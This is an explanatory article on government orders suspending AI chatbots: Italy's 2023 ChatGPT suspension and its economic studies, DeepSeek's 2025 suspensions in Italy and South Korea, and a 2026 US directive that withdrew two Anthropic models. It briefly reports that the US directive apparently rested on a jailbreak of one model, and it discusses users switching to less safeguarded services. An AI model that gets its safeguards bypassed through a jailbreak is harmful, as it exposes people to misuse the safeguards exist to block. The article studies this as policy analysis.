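# Consequences of government-ordered suspensions of widely used AI services

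## What a suspension order is and how it reaches users

A suspension order is a binding government demand to make all or part of an artificial intelligence (AI) service unavailable, for a time or until conditions are met. Most orders so far have concerned chatbots, programs that answer typed requests with text, images or computer code. A provider is the company that runs the service or the model (the trained software that produces the answers). A downstream user is a person or business whose work or product depends on that service, directly or through another company's product. Examples include a student with a ChatGPT account and a shop whose help desk passes questions to the same model under the shop's own name. The shop's customers may not know which model answers them.

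Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika, a virtual friend chatbot, in February 2023 and against ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, in March. Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. On June 12, 2026, a US government directive led the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all its customers.

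The number of such orders depends on what one counts. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026), from a company that sells tools for getting around blocks, reports 14 government bans in 13 countries on the four most popular chatbots by February 2026. Going by the countries it lists, seven apply only to government systems or devices and an eighth is a Turkish court order against some of Grok's posts, which leaves six. One of these is borderline because South Korea's regulator only recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service, and DeepSeek accepted, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. It still makes sense to count it, since the app could return only after the company had worked with the regulator on its privacy protections.

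### What it is not

When a provider retires a model, often because a newer one works better, it chooses the date and can give customers a wind-down period, the time between notice of a withdrawal and the withdrawal itself. Governments have allowed less time. Liguori and Foco (2023) note in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that the ChatGPT order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The DeepSeek order two years later also took effect on receipt.

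Companies also withdraw their own products after something goes wrong, without being ordered to. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, involving cars and robots as well as chatbots, and found that the system was stopped in only 241. Companies made that decision themselves in 76 of those cases, officials ordered it in 58, and courts ordered it in 41. In the rest, a platform or cloud host cut the system off, or an automatic technical mechanism stopped it.

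There are also countries that a provider has never served. OpenAI's list of supported places omits at least 40 countries and territories, by Surfshark's count. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), a study of ChatGPT in scientific writing, distinguishes these "supply-side" limits, set by the provider, from "demand-side" limits, set by a state such as China. A suspension is disruptive because it takes a service away from people who already depend on it, which neither of these limits does.

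A ban on government devices applies to civil servants and their IT departments. Australia, Taiwan and Canada, among others, have restricted DeepSeek this way, but the public there can still use it.

An outage is a technical failure that no one ordered and that the provider wants to fix as soon as possible. It therefore has no conditions of return, which are the changes or promises a government requires from a provider before lifting a suspension. Users may struggle to tell an outage from an order because the two can coincide. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order against DeepSeek, records that the website was limiting new registrations that day because of "large-scale malicious attacks". An Italian who failed to open an account on January 30 may have been unable to do so because of the attacks rather than the order.

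### The legal powers

Governments have relied on four kinds of power to suspend AI services. Data protection authorities can limit the processing of personal data under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in and types, so limiting the processing of people's data amounts to an order to stop serving them. Telecom regulators can restrict access from inside a country, as Malaysia's did to Grok on January 11, 2026, after two notices. The notices invoked Section 233 of the country's 1998 communications act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*. Export controls let a government decide which foreigners may receive a technology. The US Commerce Department used this power against Anthropic, according to Kahn's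 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Governments can also set rules for a class of product that bind every company offering it, as China's rules of July 2026 do for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner.

The first three of these powers predate chatbots and don't fit them closely. Italy's ChatGPT order limited the handling of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI chose to comply by blocking the country. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the American directive barred only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. (The government has not published the directive or, as Perez notes, stated its legal basis, so outsiders know its wording only from Anthropic and the press.) A narrow order can therefore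 affect all users if a company can't tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client note, tells AI companies to consider whether they now need internal controls that check users' nationality.

### The layers at which access can fail

The outermost layer of a suspension is the app store. When Apple and Google stop offering an app in a country, new users cannot download it, but existing copies keep running. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) described such a removal, and The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2025) confirmed that it did not affect people who already had the app. The website also stayed up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *South Korea Suspends Downloads of AI Chatbot DeepSeek*,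 which put DeepSeek's weekly users in the country at over a million soon after launch. In Italy, the Garante found on the day of its order that the app was gone from both stores but registered users could still log in on the web. DeepSeek had told the regulator a day earlier that it had itself removed the app.

A network block goes further, cutting off both installed apps and the website. Internet companies either refuse to carry traffic to the service's address or stop their directory servers, which translate web addresses into machine numbers, from returning the right number. The provider's own machines keep running, so users can often still reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country. A block may also miss other ways to reach the service. Grok works inside the social network X as well as on its own site, so blocking only the site's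 address may not affect the version inside X.

With geoblocking, the provider itself refuses service to connections that appear to come from a given country. OpenAI did this in Italy, so foreign visitors there lost access to ChatGPT but Italians abroad did not. Sometimes the provider states why it has refused. *ICLab* (2019), a study that measured internet censorship from many countries, found 23 websites returning error code 451, "Unavailable for Legal Reasons", and noted that other sites use the older and vaguer code 403 for the same purpose. The study also found a hint that Netflix was refusing VPN users, which other providers can try if they want to make a geoblock harder to evade.

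Providers can also disable a single function and leave the rest running. For example, a chatbot might lose its image generator but still answer questions in text. Fable 5 had a limit of this sort from its launch, with automatic filters that diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model as a fallback (the model or procedure that takes over when the usual one is unavailable). The Turkish order of July 2025 was narrower than this. The chatbot stayed available, but the court blocked some of what Grok had already posted, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

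Downstream businesses depend most on the application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software calls a model. A provider can close its public website and leave the API open, so that the public loses the chatbot but a shop's help desk that runs on the API keeps working. If the API closes, the help desk fails too, unless the shop has arranged a fallback. An order to suspend "the service" may not make clear whether it covers the website, the API or both. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set out the conditions for ChatGPT's return, mentions APIs once, in the requirement that OpenAI's privacy notice explain the service in all its forms. That suggests the regulator saw the API as part of the service, but it gives little guidance to a company that has built a product on one.

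The innermost layer is the model itself. If only the provider holds the model, withdrawing it ends access for customers everywhere at once, whichever route they use, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would keep working, so customers could use those without changing supplier.

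DeepSeek is different because it has released open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the files of such a model (its "weights", the numbers that encode what it learned in training), so no provider can switch off every copy. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* describes the model and its code as free to use and modify. A company in Milan could run the model on its own machines, or rent it from a cloud host with no tie to DeepSeek, whatever happened to the app. Perez identifies the general difficulty that an order making one party delete a file can leave other people's copies intact, and that the party a court can bind may not be the one holding the file. But a copy in Milan need not send anything to China, where DeepSeek's own service stores its users' data. An order over data transfers can therefore achieve its aim while the model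 stays in wide use, though an order over what the model can do cannot.

### What users do next, and how to measure it

People who lose a service can go without it, or they can turn to circumvention or substitution. Circumvention means that people the order was meant to cut off keep using the suspended service, typically through a VPN. Substitution means that they move to another service because the first is unavailable.

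How substitution affects safety depends on which services people switch to. Services differ in their safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit harmful use. A less safeguarded alternative is a substitute that blocks less harmful use than the suspended service. No safeguards are perfect, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. Anthropic understood the US directive to rest on a jailbreak of Fable 5. If the users who worried the government moved to a less safeguarded alternative, the order could leave the original risk in place or make it worse, and everyone else would still have lost the service.

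To find out what an order did, one needs to know what would have happened without it. Researchers can sometimes learn this from a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for one group and not for a similar one, so that its effect can be estimated. The usual method is difference-in-differences. Say that programmers' output in the country with the order falls from 100 to 80. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the order for all 20 points. But suppose output in a similar country, with no order, falls from 100 to 95 over the same days, perhaps because of the weather or the season. The method treats that drop of 5 as the part that would have happened anyway:

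(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −20 − (−5) = −15

The estimated effect of the order is −15. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains that this simplest version needs only four averages, one for each group in each period.

The subtraction is only as good as the assumption behind it, which economists call parallel trends: without the order, both countries would have seen the same change. In symbols, write $Y_0^0$ and $Y_1^0$ for output before and after the date of the order in a world where no order came. The assumption is then

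$$E(Y_1^0 - Y_0^0 \mid \text{affected}) = E(Y_1^0 - Y_0^0 \mid \text{comparison})$$

where $E$ stands for the average. No one can check this directly, because no one observes the affected country without its order. If a local holiday would have brought output there down to 90 in any case, the true effect is −10, and the sum above still gives −15. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) adds a condition of no anticipation, which fails if people change their habits before the order arrives. Sudden orders do well on that score. The comparison country must also escape the order's effects, and that is harder to guarantee when programmers in both countries work on the same projects.

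Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied the method to Italy's ChatGPT order. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, comparing Italians, whom the order affected, with Austrian and French users. Their main test covered the Monday and Tuesday before the order and the Monday and Tuesday after it. Some of the Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, so the study measures the effect of the order, which may be smaller or larger than the effect of having no chatbot. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied the same ban and found different effects for experienced and less experienced programmers.

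A worldwide withdrawal is harder to study. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, no country kept access, so none could serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare customers who relied on the model with customers who did not, but the two groups probably differed in many ways before June 2026, and it would be a strong assumption that they would have followed parallel trends without the withdrawal.

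The same four questions apply to every case, whether or not anyone has measured the effects: who lost access, what they did instead, what the provider changed before the service came back, and what the evidence cannot show. An order may cut off more or fewer people than it names.

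## Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT lasted most of April 2023 and ended after OpenAI rewrote its privacy notices and added some web forms. A Rome court later annulled the fine that followed. Because the order was sudden and applied to only one country, several teams of economists have used it as a natural experiment.

### The order

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers to the paid version, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision fining OpenAI, gives the company's account of its response. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Three days later it notified the Irish data protection authority, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland. It did not notify the Garante,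 which learned of the bug from the press.

On March 30 the Garante's president signed an urgent order that cited several problems besides the bug. In the Garante's view, OpenAI had not properly told users and non-users that it was collecting their data, and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. The bug had affected at most 440 Italians, while the order affected the 1.8 million who used ChatGPT each month.

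In a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quotes, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the president had acted alone, citing a lack of time to convene the full board, without explaining in the order what was so urgent. The criticism is fair, because all four grounds for the order described how ChatGPT had worked since its launch the previous November, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The board ratified the order on April 8, after the service had been offline for a week.

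The Garante announced the order on Friday, March 31. According to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), the order was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law. OpenAI had 20 days to reply, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, but it blocked users in Italy almost at once, before offices opened on Monday.

### What kept working

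The block did not affect every product built on OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot, a tool GitHub developed with OpenAI to suggest code as a programmer types, kept working, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's own API stayed open to Italian customers. GitHub Copilot kept working, which suggests that it did, but this is weak evidence because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which had its own agreement with OpenAI. A small Italian firm would have bought access from OpenAI directly.

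Italians had few other chatbots to turn to. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives that were still accessible, but this seems to be a mistake. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, checked the release dates and found that Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. (They did not check Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.)

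### The conditions and the return

OpenAI emailed the Garante on April 3, met its board by video on April 5, and sent it letters over the next two days asking it to lift the order. On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions. ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had met the first seven, and OpenAI could meet the last two later.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it trains models on personal data, including data about non-users | April 30 | Published a policy on training |
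| 2. Let people in Italy object to training on data about them from third parties | April 30 | Added a web form for users in Europe |
| 3. Let them have false information about themselves corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | April 30 | Took requests by form or email, and kept researching how to make corrections |
| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they first return | April 30 | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a pop-up window |
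| 5. Stop relying on the user contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | April 30 | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| 6. Let users opt out of training on their own data | April 30 | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' ages and keep minors out | April 30 | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| 8. Plan a system that verifies ages | May 31, to start by September 30 | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to run the checks |
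| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | May 15 | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two newspapers |

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back the same day. The company could meet them with notices, forms and a pop-up window, without retraining a model, which is probably why it needed only 17 days.

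The Garante let ChatGPT return although OpenAI had met the two hardest demands only in part. OpenAI did not yet have a reliable way to correct what ChatGPT said about a person. The Garante had also asked for an age gate that would exclude minors, but OpenAI's gate admitted anyone aged 13 to 17 who said that a parent had agreed, and a ten-year-old could get in by entering a false date of birth.

Some of these changes might have come without a suspension. OpenAI told the Garante that it had started documenting its legal basis for training in January and had finished a first draft on February 24. But on the day of the order, its privacy policy was only in English, did not explain that OpenAI trained its models on users' conversations, and had nothing for non-users. The order was probably the main reason for the new notices and forms, but less so for the legal paperwork. Some of the benefit also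 reached people outside Italy, since OpenAI offered a new opt-out form across the EU, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The Garante had more trouble enforcing the conditions that came due after ChatGPT returned. OpenAI ran its information campaign without first agreeing on the content with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly on May 18, and in June it judged a revised plan unlikely to reach enough people. Because ChatGPT was already back online, the Garante would have needed a new order or a fine to enforce the condition.

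### The fine and its annulment

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and on November 2, 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue for 2023. The fine comprised €9 million for the failings over transparency, legal basis and age checks, €5.68 million for the botched information campaign, and €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the breach that had started the case. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign and passed the question of ChatGPT's accuracy to the Irish authority.

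OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision because the Garante was no longer the right authority when it made the decision.

Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when the Garante suspended ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings, the Irish authority formally recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base. According to a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, if a company sets up an EU base while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority there.

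The Garante argued that this rule applied only to violations that were still going on, and that OpenAI's had ended before February 2024. The court disagreed, because the opinion's wording says it is "mainly" about continuing violations, which does not exclude those that have ended. The judge also thought that the authority responsible for the case should be identified before deciding how long a violation had lasted, which is part of the merits. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

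PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so the judgment does not settle whether the complaints that took ChatGPT offline in 2023 were right. The full reasons, which became available in May, show that the ruling did not overturn the substance of the Garante's decision, although the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) had described it that way when it came out.

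The court was not asked to rule on the suspension order itself. The court noted that the GDPR lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's regulator is the lead authority. A regulator like the Garante can therefore probably still suspend a service quickly, but the lead authority may be the one to decide on a fine afterwards.

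### Effects on programmers

The most quoted figure about the ban, that it cut Italian programmers' output by about 50% for two business days, comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, published while ChatGPT was still offline in Italy. The figure refers to something much narrower than overall output.

The 50% fall was in releases, the finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to download. It applies only to developers who listed a company or other organization on their GitHub profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban reduced that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the 1,786 Italians in the study listed an organization, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer Italians publishing a release on each of two days.

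The paper's other measures, total GitHub activity and two broader measures of coding work, did not change significantly. Developers without an organization showed no significant effect on any measure. The main results contain 16 estimates of the ban's effect (four measures, two groups of users, two periods), and only one, for releases, is statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, 16 tests would produce about one false positive by chance.

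The second paper, from 2024, covers a larger sample of over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, on four working days before the ban and four after it. The main measure is whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which about 23% did. The ban had no significant effect on this measure for Italians as a whole.

The paper then splits users by account age. Users who had joined before 2017, labelled "experienced", did not change their overall output significantly. They seemed to close fewer "issues", the bug reports and small tasks that projects keep in a list, although this result is weaker after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Newer users became about 10% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The evidence for the increase in accepted changes remains strong after the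 correction, while the evidence for more work is weaker.

The paper suggests that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had been misleading them. It cites a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, and people reading the answers missed the errors 39% of the time. Experienced programmers are more likely to notice a bad answer, while beginners may build on it and lose time. The paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out another explanation, that ChatGPT was a distraction. Its appendix also shows that the time newer Italian users spent working on GitHub rose by about 16%, so some of the extra output may have come from longer hours.

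The two papers can both be right, because they measure different things. A team that loses a tool on Monday might postpone a release until Thursday but write as much code as usual. Releases would then drop for two days while overall activity stayed level, which matches the papers' combined findings. The second paper is sounder, however. It has over four times as many users, checks whether the same pattern appears in weeks without a ban (it does not), and corrects for multiple tests. Its authors also state that it supersedes the first. Quoting the 50% figure as a fall in output would be misleading.

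### A longer window

Because four working days is a short time in a software project, Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, covering the eight before the ban, the four during it and the four after it. They matched Italians with French and Portuguese developers who had similar profiles and past activity. They measured productivity by the number of new projects, code updates and proposed code changes. They measured knowledge sharing by the number of code reviews, issue reports and discussions, and skill acquisition by the number of programming languages a developer used for the first time.

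One study estimated that the ban reduced Italian productivity by 6.4%. It also estimated an 8.4% reduction in skill acquisition, but this result is tentative because it was significant only at the 10% level. Both returned to normal once ChatGPT was available again.

The result for knowledge sharing is harder to interpret. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, but afterward it rose to 9.6% above its pre-ban level. The paper's summary attributes this increase to ChatGPT access, but Italians had access both before and after the ban, so access alone cannot explain the difference. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the tool's return freed up time for helping others, though it is not obvious why it would free up more time in May than it had in March.

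The productivity result is stronger, though it varies from week to week. Output was about 8% lower in the first week and 7% lower in the fourth, with little or no measurable change in the two weeks between. The fourth week included April 25, a public holiday in Italy that fell on a Tuesday, so many people may also have taken Monday off. The study adjusts for official working days but not for extra days off. Portugal had the same holiday, but France did not. The first-week drop looks like a better guide to the effect of losing ChatGPT, and it suggests that people mostly recovered from the disruption.

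This study's findings on beginners contradict those of Kreitmeir and Raschky. Developers in the newest quarter of accounts became 15.2% less productive during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also estimate a clear drop among Italians overall in the first week, when the earlier paper found none. The two studies also define beginners differently and use different comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues count how much people did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether people did anything, although they report a similar pattern when they use counts.

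It is therefore unclear whether beginners gained or lost. The evidence supports a modest effect on programmers overall, between no change and a fall of about 6%. All of these studies use public GitHub projects, so they miss companies' private code, and they rely on the locations users give on their profiles.

The ban also served as a natural experiment in share trading, where Bertomeu and co-authors found wider bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers for a share and the lowest price a seller will accept. It tends to widen when traders worry that others know more than they do, so the result would make sense if some investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret company news. Wider spreads make trading more expensive, but this is a much smaller harm than a business being unable to operate.

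### How many people got around the block

Italians started looking for ways around the block as soon as the working week began. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban, then compared this with actual searches. On Monday, April 3, Italian interest was 52 points above the estimate on Google's 0-to-100 scale. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week, as would be expected if people stopped searching once they found a tool. The data don't show how many people searched or whether they bought a VPN.

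Ordinary use of Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from, did not change in Italy, but use of its "bridges", which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 9%. The paper interprets this increase as people trying to reach ChatGPT without detection. I expect the link to ChatGPT is weaker, since a bridge hides Tor from the user's internet provider or employer, and OpenAI's website was the one refusing the connection.

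Companies that sell VPNs reported far larger increases, such as a 400% rise in demand. These figures are weak evidence because the companies profit from the impression that everyone is buying a VPN, and because, without a starting number, a 400% rise could mean an increase from just 100 sign-ups a day to 500. The figures also do not show how many buyers wanted to use ChatGPT or how many managed to reach it.

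People probably bypassed the block more often at home than at work, since many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out.

### What a ban in 2023 can tell us about 2026

The Italian studies are a good guide to what happens when people lose access to a chatbot they use occasionally. A programmer without ChatGPT in April 2023 could search the web, ask a colleague or write the code unaided. Software that calls a model automatically has no such options unless someone has built a fallback. Few firms depended on AI in this way in 2023, and the block may not have affected those that did, so the studies provide almost no evidence about downstream failures.

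The GitHub studies also average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. The tool was four months old, and its 1.8 million monthly users made up about 3% of Italy's population, though the share among programmers was surely higher. If a quarter of Italian developers used ChatGPT and the others were unaffected, a 6.4% fall across the whole group would mean a fall of about 26% among users. If every developer relied on the tool as much as those users did, the average fall would also be about 26%.

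The finding about beginners is even less likely to carry over. If they did better without ChatGPT in 2023 because it had been giving them so many wrong answers, losing a much more accurate model could easily make them do worse.

The Italian data also cannot show which services users would switch to if a chatbot were suspended in 2026. Bard and Claude were not yet available in Italy, so people who wanted a chatbot had more reason to get around the block than to switch. Users in 2026 have many services to choose from, some with weaker safeguards. The ban was short, and OpenAI was in talks with the Garante within days. Firms have little reason to rebuild their systems around another service if they expect the first one back within weeks, but they might switch permanently if the suspension is open-ended.

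## DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea, 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that, according to Fortune (2025), matched its Western competitors at a fraction of the cost. Millions of people downloaded it within days, and regulators in several countries soon objected to how the company handled users' data. Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing data about people there. South Korea persuaded it to halt new downloads for ten weeks while it fixed its practices. In Germany, the Berlin regulator asked Apple and Google to block the app, and they refused.

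### Italy's order

On January 28 the Garante asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China. The Garante's press release *IA* (2025) warned of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

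The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante checked that people in Italy could still use DeepSeek's website, and considered it beyond doubt that the company offered services there. This reasoning is a little weak, because the GDPR's preamble says that a website being accessible from the EU is not enough to show this. But DeepSeek had also had an app in the Italian app stores, which is better evidence that it offered its service in Italy.

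The Garante issued its order on January 30, two days after its first letter. A second press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called DeepSeek's reply "entirely unsatisfactory", and the order treated it as a failure to cooperate. The Garante also found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was incomplete, was only in English, and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. DeepSeek had not appointed an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of foreign companies. It also stored users' data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of security rules.

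The Garante's order covers the whole DeepSeek service, including the app, the website and related software. It imposes a "definitive" limit on processing, although the Garante described the limit as an urgent step pending its investigation. The Garante had set conditions for ChatGPT's return in 2023, but the DeepSeek order has none.

The Garante's order also binds only DeepSeek. The Garante gave no instructions to Apple, Google or Italian internet companies, so blocking Italian users from the website was left to DeepSeek, which denied that the law applied to it. Ignoring the order can lead to fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to enforce against a company with no office in the EU.

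DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court. In August 2026 the Garante's page for the order still did not link to any later decision, so the limit appears to remain in force. It is unclear whether the investigation has ended.

### South Korea's agreement

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek on January 31 and began its own technical analysis of the service. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on February 10 and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide. The PIPC expected the fixes to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service before making them. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on February 15, according to the PIPC's statement in Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025).

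The PIPC found that DeepSeek was sending user information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the regulator did not yet know why.

A PIPC official contrasted this agreement with Italy, where the official said the authorities had suspended the service themselves. The official knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended it voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily. But DeepSeek had removed the Italian app itself, so the two cases differ less than the official suggested. The bigger difference is that DeepSeek accepted that it had to follow South Korean law.

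This may have been partly because DeepSeek could get its app back into the Korean stores by cooperating, while in Italy it had already left the app stores and said it did not want the market. The PIPC had also been in contact with the company for two weeks before the suspension, compared with two days for the Garante.

### What the PIPC found

The PIPC announced its findings on DeepSeek on April 24, after a little under ten weeks. Its review of six other AI services the year before had taken about five months. DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

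One of the four was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek had been sending it the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that the transfers were necessary for security and to improve the service. The PIPC said neither purpose required whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10.

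DeepSeek had also trained its models on what users typed without letting them opt out. It added an opt-out on March 17, after the PIPC raised the problem. The company said it did not collect data from children under 14, but Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) noted that DeepSeek did not check anyone's age at registration. The company added age checks during the inspection.

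DeepSeek had caused some alarm by stating in its privacy policy that it collected the patterns and rhythms of users' typing. The company told the PIPC that it had never collected this information in any country and had written the clause while still designing the service. It deleted the clause.

The PIPC then issued a "corrective recommendation" that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, and publish a privacy policy in Korean. It gave separate advice on children's data, security and a proper local representative.

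A PIPC corrective recommendation becomes an enforceable order if the company accepts it within 10 days, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. This procedure suits cases where a foreign company might otherwise dispute the regulator's authority, because the company agrees to be bound.

The PIPC let DeepSeek decide when to bring the app back once it had made the corrections. DeepSeek restored it on April 28, four days after the announcement and 72 days after downloads stopped. By then it had published a Korean policy with a supplement for South Korea, but the PIPC had not yet confirmed that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025.

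Korean users' data can still go to China. The new policy names four recipients, three of them Chinese, and says that users may refuse the transfer. South Korea also got DeepSeek to stop sharing prompts with Volcano. These changes are an improvement, but they would not satisfy a regulator who objects to any transfer that leaves the data within reach of the Chinese authorities.

### How many Koreans used it

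Public estimates of DeepSeek's Korean audience come from market research firms. The PIPC had no estimate of its own, according to the Associated Press, which cited a figure from Wiseapp Retail of 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January. Another firm, IGAWorks, publishes daily figures through its Mobile Index service. Bloomingbit reported these daily users of the app:

| Date (2025) | Daily users |
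|---|---|
| January 28 | 191,556 |
| January 29 | 132,781 |
| January 30 | 96,751 |
| February 4 | 74,688 |

The two firms' estimates are hard to reconcile. Even if every day of the week had matched the January 28 peak, the daily user counts would add up to only about 1.34 million, so a weekly total of 1.2 million users would mean that hardly anyone opened the app on more than one day.

Whatever the true level of use, it fell by 61% in the week after the peak, before the suspension began. New installations fell even faster, from 171,257 on January 28 to 20,452 in early February, according to Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet*. Korean ministries and companies were blocking DeepSeek on their own systems at the time, and initial curiosity about the app was probably fading.

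No comparable figures seem to be public for the suspension or the weeks after the app returned, so the suspension's effect on use is unknown. Even a clear fall in use between January and May would be weak evidence that the suspension reduced it, because DeepSeek was also becoming less popular in places that had not suspended it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reported in July that DeepSeek's average monthly downloads had fallen by more than 72% from about 81 million in the first quarter, and attributed the fall to quality problems and the delay of its next model.

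Some Koreans may have moved to ChatGPT. Its weekly mobile users rose from around 1.5 million at the turn of the year to 2,025,546 in the week of February 3 and 2,092,797 in the week of February 10, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads*. ChatGPT had gained most of those users before DeepSeek downloads stopped on the Saturday evening of the second week, although the article says that growth accelerated after the download ban. If DeepSeek's troubles helped ChatGPT, the warnings and workplace bans are more likely to be the cause than the suspension.

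### Germany's request to Apple and Google

DeepSeek has no base in the EU, so regulators in other EU countries could act against it too. On May 6, 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, gave the company the choice of removing its app from the German app stores, stopping data transfers to China, or meeting the GDPR's requirements for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these.

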